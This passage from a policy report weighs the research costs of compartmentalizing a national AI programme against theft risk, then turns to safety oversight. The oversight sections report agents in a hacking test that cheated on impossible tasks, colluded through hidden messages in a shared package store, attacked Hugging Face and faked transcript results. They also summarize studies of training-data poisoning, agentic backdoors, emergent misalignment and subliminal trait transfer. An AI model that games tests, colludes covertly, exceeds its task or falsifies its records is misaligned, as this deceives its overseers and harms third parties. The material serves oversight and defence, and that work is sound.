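The four-month gap exists despite a good deal of copying, and a programme that stopped all leaks might keep a longer lead. If rivals catch up mostly by distilling released models, withholding a model would hold them back for as long as it stays private. It would make much less difference if they would discover the same methods anyway.

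Reasoning models offer some evidence of independent discovery. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without showing its full reasoning or explaining its training in detail. Just over four months later, DeepSeek published R1 and the main method behind it, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. A related model, R1-Zero, learned without worked examples of reasoning and scored 71 percent on the AIME test. DeepSeek may still have had help from distilled data, as the US agencies allege, and it knew from o1 that the approach could work.

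A rival can catch up even if secrecy holds. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a practical form of public-key encryption in 1973, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published essentially the same system in 1977 without knowing about his work.

A four-month lead can still be worth a lot. If the computing needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months, a developer whose methods are four months out of date needs about 1.4 times as much, which would raise the cost of a $600 million pretraining run to about $850 million. This estimate assumes the whole lag comes from methods, although chips and data surely explain some of it.

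Compartments also take time to set up. The Pentagon's process allows up to 210 days for a decision on a new special access program, almost three months longer than Epoch's estimated lag. A programme should therefore reserve its strictest compartments for methods that rivals are unlikely to find soon, and protect the rest with access lists that it can change in a day.

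## What compartments cost in research speed

Even well-chosen compartments slow research. Researchers wait for permission, repeat work another team has finished and find mistakes late. Some people won't take the job, and some useful combinations of ideas never occur to anyone. Economists have measured how secrecy holds back work that builds on earlier ideas, though not in AI. The evidence on the other effects is mostly anecdotes, official time limits and expert opinion.

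### Where the time goes

In a hypothetical example, four teams each run 25 experiments, choosing from the same list of 100 promising ideas. If they coordinate, they can test all 100. If each team picks at random without knowing what the others are doing, they will test only about 68 different ideas on average, and the other 32 experiments will be repeats. Some repetition is useful as a check, but this much is wasteful when each run occupies thousands of chips.

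Waiting can slow research as much. Suppose a project takes 100 working days and has to stop 12 times until someone in another compartment answers a question. If each answer takes three days instead of an hour, the project takes about 35 days longer. At RAND's ISL4, nobody may open the most sensitive material alone, so an absent colleague can also stop the work.

An error usually costs more the later it is found. An engineer who knows both the data and the optimiser might notice a bad assumption during a small test run. If that knowledge is split between compartments, the developer may not find the error until it has spent $600 million on pretraining. The uranium tanks at Oak Ridge show that such errors happen, but not how often. Szilard's complaint about delays to the bomb and the A-12 contractors' claim against the government are similarly limited as evidence, because nobody could repeat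 either project without the secrecy.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940, Congress let the US Patent Office order an invention kept secret and withhold its patent if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25. They applied to inventions as varied as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The office lifted nearly all of those still in force on November 30, 1945.

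Any of four reviewing agencies could trigger an order, but all four had to agree to lift it early, which took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to play safe and leave the order in place. Congress later limited each order to one year unless the agency that wanted it asked for a renewal. An AI programme could also put expiry dates on its compartments so that they don't stay in place by default.

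*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used the common end date to estimate secrecy's effect on later inventions. An invention filed in 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Reviewers chose the more important inventions for secrecy, which would bias a simple comparison with public patents. Gross therefore compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical class, then looked at how the gap differed between early and late filings. For each patent, he checked whether any patent granted by 1979 cited it.

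Many of the firms affected had no contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the wartime research agency. A secret patent filed in 1945 was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to be cited by these firms than one filed in 1940, relative to comparable public patents. The pattern did not appear for patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left public, or in citations from the inventor's own firm, which already knew about the invention. Both results suggest that secrecy itself caused the difference.

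The loss seems to have been temporary. Patents kept secret longer received fewer citations from inventions filed three or four years after them, but the gap faded for later inventions. Gross describes this as a missing generation of follow-on work. Three years is a very long delay in AI, though it might be tolerable in most industries.

OSRD's contractors showed no detectable effect. They could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers and other reliable firms, so a workable way to share across a boundary may remove much of the harm. But the government was also their customer, which could explain the result equally well.

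Secrecy also drove firms out of the affected fields. Among firms without OSRD contracts, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a firm's wartime applications in a field that were under secrecy orders was associated with a drop of about 4 points in its chance of patenting in that field in 1946–50. For firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the drop was about 7 points. Some firms may have continued the research and kept the results as trade secrets. Gross thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

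The orders did protect the inventions. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become noticeably more common in books and other patents until 1945. The catalogues that the chemical company Du Pont published in 1944 and 1946 listed about 10 percent of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents, but almost none from secret patents.

These figures don't transfer directly to an AI laboratory. The wartime firms lost their patent rights and often their chance to sell the invention, whereas a researcher in a compartment still has a salary and a project. But a compartment can also do harm that the orders didn't, because it separates colleagues who are building the same product. The total effect of the orders is also unknown, since the fields with the most secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war.

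### Other studies of restricted access

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) also found substantial losses from a quite different restriction, the First World War and the boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies that followed. Scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad became less productive than those who had relied on leading research from home, publishing fewer papers in top journals and producing less work that earned Nobel nominations. The decline was twice as large for scientists who depended on the top 1 percent of research as for those who depended on the top 3 percent.

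If AI research is similar, a laboratory slows its own progress most when it restricts access to the few best methods. Thieves would also want those methods most, so a programme can't avoid the slowdown by protecting only its most valuable secrets.

Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared human genes that the company Celera sequenced first with those that the public Human Genome Project sequenced first. Celera charged companies for its data and restricted its redistribution. These limits lasted at most two years, until the public project released the same sequences, but they reduced later research and product development on Celera's genes by about 20 to 30 percent. In later work with Bhaven Sampat, Williams found that gene patents had no important effect of this kind, perhaps because a patent publishes the information it protects.

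### What experts expect in AI laboratories

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that security measures that substantially harmed productivity, collaboration and culture were highly controversial among the experts they consulted for RAND. The experts disagreed about whether the protection justified the harm for a particular organisation, but they generally did not dispute that strong security was needed or that it had these drawbacks.

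According to RAND's study, the first two insight levels (ISL1 and ISL2) should add little burden. ISL3 would impose noticeable constraints, and ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a laboratory operates. At ISL5, the rules allow no exceptions, even when a system is down. The experts in the study came mostly from security, so they probably understood the measures better than how those measures would affect research.

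The ISL5 rule bars anyone from working in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, which the study considers especially hard on AI research. The rule would have been a problem for the engineers who investigated PaLM's sudden errors, because they had to vary the data and the checkpoint together. A laboratory could either put both in one large compartment, which would give a spy more to steal, or accept that nobody could run that experiment.

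ISL5 would also make the jobs less attractive. It rules out remote work on protected methods and might require some staff to live on site. It also limits access to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign nationals. A senior researcher at a leading American laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were foreign-born. Applying this rule strictly could therefore make many good candidates ineligible.

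Harris and Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, recommend new sites far from cities and expect some researchers to refuse to move there or live under close surveillance. But they suspect, from conversations with researchers, that many of the best would come anyway because they see the work as a calling. Researchers can say in an interview that they would move without committing to it, so a programme should make some real offers before it relies on this guess.

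*America's Superintelligence Project* argues that falling behind China is equally bad whether the cause is theft or security rules that slow American researchers. It also argues that the United States has no lead to lose until it secures its laboratories, since China can take whatever they produce. To reconcile speed with security, the report recommends that the government help pay for tools that make highly secure work more convenient. It claims workable prototypes could be ready within 12 months but gives no public details.

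Neither report measures how much slower a compartmentalized laboratory would be. If any AI company has run a controlled comparison of teams with and without compartments, it has not widely publicized the result.

### When AI agents do much of the research

In February 2025, insiders told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of their laboratory's code, and that they expected that share to reach 75 percent by the end of the year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code in May 2026.

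Code is only part of research, and in September 2026 Anthropic estimated more broadly that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and no outside group has confirmed them. Even so, a programme that starts now should plan for agents to do a large share of the work.

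An agent can carry information across a boundary in at least two ways. If it can open every team's files, someone in SUMMIT can ask it an innocent question and get an answer based on ALPINE's recipe. The laboratory can prevent this by giving the agent only the access rights of the person it is working for. But if engineers have also trained the model on ALPINE's code and logs, the recipe may be in its weights, and file permissions won't keep it from other users. Starting at ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include limits on using secret methods as training data, and at ISL4 they ban coding assistants that send data to an outside company.

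An agent confined to one compartment avoids these leaks but is less useful. It can't warn its user that another team tried the same idea last month, and it may write code for a version of the data pipeline that no longer exists. Each compartment also needs a way to run the model. Separate copies give thieves more places to steal the weights, while a shared server lets its administrators see every compartment's requests.

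A possible compromise is an agent that can read everything but may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether anyone has already run a given experiment. The programme could erase the agent's working memory after each question, which it can't do with a human reviewer. Such an agent would prevent much of the duplication in the example with four teams. But a thousand answers a day for a year could convey up to 46 kilobytes, or roughly 7,500 words of text, so the programme would have to limit the number of questions.

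As research gets faster, human approvals also delay it proportionally more. If a project needs 20 days of work and five days of waiting for permission, the wait adds 25 percent to its length. If agents reduce the work to four days and the approvals still take five, the wait more than doubles the project's length. Security officers will then be under pressure to approve requests without reading them, or to let another AI system approve them.

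AI agents make it easier to measure how much compartments hinder research. A laboratory could give the same 50 research problems to two groups of identical agents, let one group share everything and divide the other into compartments. It could then compare the time taken, computing used and experiments repeated. The results would not cover morale or recruitment, but they would be better evidence than anything now available on how much a particular set of boundaries hinders research.

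### When compartments pay

A programme can compare that cost with the lead it hopes to protect, using five quantities:

- *L* is its lead over the nearest rival, in months.
- *T* is how long it will work under compartments, in months.
- *s* is the share of its progress that compartments cost.
- *p* is the chance that a theft erases the lead during that time without compartments.
- *q* is the same chance with compartments.

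If the rival's pace doesn't change, the expected lead at the end is:

without compartments: (1 − *p*) × *L*

with compartments: (1 − *q*) × (*L* − *sT*)

The second is larger as long as:

*s* < (*L* ÷ *T*) × (*p* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

Suppose a programme has a four-month lead, about the gap that Epoch AI estimated between closed and open-weight models, and that compartments would reduce the chance of a theft that erases it from 60 to 20 percent over a year. These probabilities are invented. Without compartments, the expected lead is 0.4 × 4, or 1.6 months. If compartments slow progress by 10 percent, the programme loses 1.2 months of its lead over the year, and the expected lead is 0.8 × 2.8, or about 2.2 months. If they slow progress by 20 percent, the expected lead is about 1.3 months, which is worse than without compartments. The break-even point is a slowdown of about 17 percent.

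| Lead | Time under compartments | Chance of theft without compartments | Chance with them | Highest slowdown worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 year | 60% | 20% | 17% |
| 4 months | 1 year | 60% | 50% | 7% |
| 4 months | 1 year | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| 12 months | 1 year | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| 4 months | 2 years, same yearly risks | 84% | 36% | 12.5% |

The second row shows how much depends on whether compartments work. If China has already penetrated the laboratories, as Harris and Harris believe, *p* is close to 100 percent. If compartments then reduced the risk to 20 percent, a programme with a four-month lead could accept a slowdown of up to 33 percent for a year. But if the spies already inside end up on the access lists, *q* is close to 100 percent too, and compartments slow the programme while barely reducing the risk.

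The formula assumes that a theft takes the whole lead, but stealing one method may close only part of it. If a theft erased half the lead, the break-even slowdown in the first row would fall from 17 to about 7 percent. *L* should also leave out any part of the lead that rivals could remove by distilling released models or finding the same methods themselves. But a programme, whether or not it is ahead of its rivals, might accept a greater slowdown to keep a method for building cyberweapons from criminals.

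It also helps to do the calculation separately for each proposed compartment. A compartment that covers 5 percent of the programme's work and slows that work by 30 percent reduces the programme's overall progress by about 1.5 percent, provided the other teams don't have to wait for its results. A boundary between the data and training teams could affect nearly everyone, so it would have to prevent far more theft to be worth having.

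## Giving safety reviewers a view of the whole system

A boundary between the data and training teams can also hide a fault that neither team could find alone. The finished model may do something harmful even if every performer's part passes its own tests, because the model's behaviour depends on weights that all the parts produce together. Similarly, the boxes of uranium on either side of a wall at Oak Ridge were dangerous together, even if each side seemed safe when checked alone.

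Since 2025, researchers have tested several ways this can happen in language models. Most of the models were far smaller than frontier ones, so the results are better evidence of what is possible than of how likely it is.

### Planted documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how much text an attacker must plant in a model's training data to give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each planted document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, which taught the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

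One hundred planted documents were too few to install a backdoor reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, that training set contained about 260 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing a planted one. A reviewer who has only the finished model must guess the trigger that activates the backdoor.

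This has happened outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator who put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. The text let users bypass the model's safeguards.

Souly and colleagues' backdoor triggered a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and they did not test whether it survives post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used clean data to train them as agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor made an agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's script.

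In one test, 0.1 percent of the pretraining text, or about half a million documents, was poisoned, and the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". The largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1 percent. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model did so on 1.4 percent of prompts, a result from a single training run. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would need to plant a dangerous action in a finished agent.

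Tests immediately after pretraining detected little, because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. The clean post-training taught them the format and so brought out the backdoor. One reviewer could have approved the base model and another the post-training data, and both would have missed the backdoor. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability.

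### Poison divided between two stages

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether checking one stage at a time is enough. They tried to make models of up to 8 billion parameters answer harmful requests that ended with a particular sentence. The first stage of post-training used example answers. In the second, a separate "reward model" learned people's preferences and scored the main model's answers, and the main model was trained to raise those scores.

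Poisoning only the examples failed because clean preference training suppressed the backdoor. Poisoning only the preferences also failed, even when the attacker altered 5 percent of them. Poisoning both worked on the larger models but not on the smallest.

Testing each performer's data by adding it to an otherwise clean run would have cleared both performers in this case. Removing each performer's data in turn from the complete run works better, because the behaviour stops when either poisoned set is missing, which implicates both. Only someone with access to every stage can run this test, and they must already have seen the bad behaviour or know the trigger.

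The attack depended on using the same trigger in both stages. When the researchers used different triggers, as two attackers working independently would, the attack had almost no effect in this arrangement. The danger to a programme therefore comes from two performers colluding, or from a spy service with people in both.

Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor in the examples. Clean preference training suppressed it, but they concluded that the training had deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining still worked after clean post-training. A programme therefore can't assume that a trustworthy last performer will remove backdoors that earlier performers planted.

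### Narrow training with broad effects

A performer can also cause harm well outside the job it was hired to do. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did.

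The effect practically disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the answers contained the same flawed code. A reviewer who saw only the answers could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

Other researchers have since reproduced the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extended it to incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder for reviewers to spot. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each with narrow training in one subject, on 168 questions outside those subjects. The medical model misbehaved in 26.8 percent of its answers, the finance model in 34.5 percent and the sport model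 in 27.3 percent.

The effect is uneven, so a short test can miss it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on each test question before narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. A reviewer who can examine the model from before that training may therefore have a better idea of which questions to test.

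A contractor hired to improve a model's coding would probably test only its coding. The programme should repeat a broad set of safety tests after every such job, and the testers should see both the questions and the answers in the contractor's data.

### Traits in data that looks unrelated

Some training data can pass on a trait that a reviewer couldn't detect by reading it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained another copy of the original model on the lists. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. The effect generally required both models to start from the same base, as they often would if participants in one programme generated training data for one another.

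In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found much narrower conditions for the effect. LoRA saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In their experiments on openly available models, the trait transferred only when that addition was neither too small nor too large, and it did not transfer at all when they trained every weight. They couldn't examine the training service behind the original GPT results because OpenAI does not publish how it works.

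The trait also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. A model trained to like wolves under instructions that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers under the same instructions, but in only 0.9 percent under instructions that called it Qwen. This makes the effect less dangerous than it first seemed, but a reviewer who used the wrong instructions would miss it. Each dataset should come with a record of which model wrote it and under what instructions.

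### What METR could see at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave outsiders a real incident to investigate. On August 26, OpenAI and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

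OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be hacked in the way the task requires. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

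Nobody could have worked this out from one part of the system, because the explanation depends on the flawed test, the shared software store and the agents' reasoning together. In a divided programme, those could belong to three different performers. One would see a lot of failed tasks, and another would see some strangely named files.

Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine researchers and received 1.2 million message board entries and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they asked for more, OpenAI added a set chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Their return visits led them to revise their report substantially.

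The investigators could also check one kind of record against another. They traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, which showed that they had transcripts from nearly all the agents that mattered. Checking records against each other was important because about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked results. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but they may have missed better ones.

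The investigators couldn't run the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, and they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information. It removed some details of how it had trained and used that model, though the investigators say that, apart from the removals they point out, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. The agreement also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could partly explain the behaviour, but the investigators could not follow this up.

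Because of the volume of material, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. Copies of that model made up about 5 percent of the agents, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

METR wants much more access for a full investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would run every model involved, search its training data and ideally retrain it with parts of the data removed. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised OpenAI's terms as extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

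A compartmentalized programme should give its investigators access to every compartment before anything goes wrong. If they had to apply to each one after an incident, the records could be gone by the time they got in.

### How compartments can help safety

Compartments also limit what a saboteur can do. Banerjee and Aarne count insiders among the main threats to a model's integrity and worry about "secret loyalties", where someone trains a model to work covertly for them. They recommend defences such as strict access controls and logs that nobody can alter. In their hypothetical scenario, Chinese spies break into an AI company's systems, work out how it filters training data, and fill public code repositories with poisoned text that the filters will pass. Keeping the filters' rules in a small compartment would make this attack harder.

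The experiments with two poisoned stages also support this view. In the pipeline with a reward model, an attacker who poisoned only one of the stages failed, so dividing the stages between performers who don't trust each other forces a saboteur to find an accomplice. A faction at the top of the programme that wants a model loyal to itself would need one too. But if nobody outside the faction can see enough to recognise what it has done, it has fewer people to deceive.

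Keeping safety tests secret is also useful. The agents at OpenAI tried to fake their transcripts because they had read the published ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that a scorer would check the transcripts for cheating. A training team that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass, intentionally or not.

A programme can get most of these benefits by granting permission to change something separately from permission to read it. Performers should be able to change only their own part, while safety reviewers should be able to read the whole system but not change it.

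### Four designs for oversight

The most direct design is a small team with access to every compartment. Under the Pentagon's rules, its members would need access at the umbrella level. They would trace each dataset to its source, run the removal tests and investigate incidents. They should not report to the integrator, who has a schedule to keep and may have caused the problem they are investigating. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separating the people who measure risk from those who manage it, and giving a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model. Technical teams would report at fixed intervals, whenever computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list agreed in advance.

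Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the laboratory. They are more independent than employees but take longer to learn how things work, and six days is hardly enough. They also need a list of every model the laboratory has, because without it they would test only the models they were shown. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that models in internal use get little or no outside scrutiny, and that some of them have no safeguards or, for research, are deliberately trained to behave badly.

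An outside auditor checks whether people follow the rules. She can compare access lists with what employees can open, and what reviewers requested with what they received. She doesn't need the training recipe for this, so she adds very little risk. However, she can't judge whether the model is safe.

Reporting channels are for the engineer who notices something odd and isn't allowed to describe it to anyone outside her compartment. Whoever receives her report must already have access to its subject. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a channel that must resolve concerns as well as record them, and a representative who can argue the engineer's case so that she stays anonymous. Anonymity will be difficult in a small compartment, because if only four people know a fact, a report that mentions it must have come from one of them.

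For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

Congress could not easily replace any of these, especially if the programme were a waived SAP.

### More reviewers, more people to recruit

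Letting reviewers see everything adds risk because each one is another person a spy service can recruit. Suppose 20 people already see the whole programme and each has a 1 percent chance of working for a foreign state. The chance that at least one does is about 18 percent. Adding six reviewers raises it to 23 percent. Outside organisations bring other risks. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access the company had given a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

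Reviewers need to inspect the model, but they can do so without a copy. They can work in or beside a weight enclave, send in their tests and take out only a written report. A 10,000-word report is about 60 kilobytes, far too small to contain the roughly 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model. Reviewers would remember some of the methods, and that leak could be serious. But in the earlier example of a $1,000 million programme, someone who leaves with only the methods still has a completion cost of 80 percent, so a reviewer working this way wouldn't hold a complete capability.

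The arrangement makes reviewing slower. A reviewer who thinks of a new test on Monday might have to wait until Friday for the programme to approve the software. The programme also has to check any material that leaves, and a security officer could use that power to remove embarrassing conclusions. The rules should allow the officer to delete technical secrets but not findings, and reviewers should be able to appeal deletions to the board.

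### The September 2026 commitments

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedding third-party evaluators in AI laboratories. Anthropic committed to accepting them whatever its rivals did. Later that month, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

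It is unclear how much of this the companies had done by early December 2026. Convincing evidence would include the evaluators' names, the models and records they can open, and their right to publish without the company's approval. For the accord, it would include the name of each company's auditor and what the auditor must check. A company could technically keep both promises with an evaluator who sees only finished models and an auditor who reads only policies, neither of whom would have found the message board.
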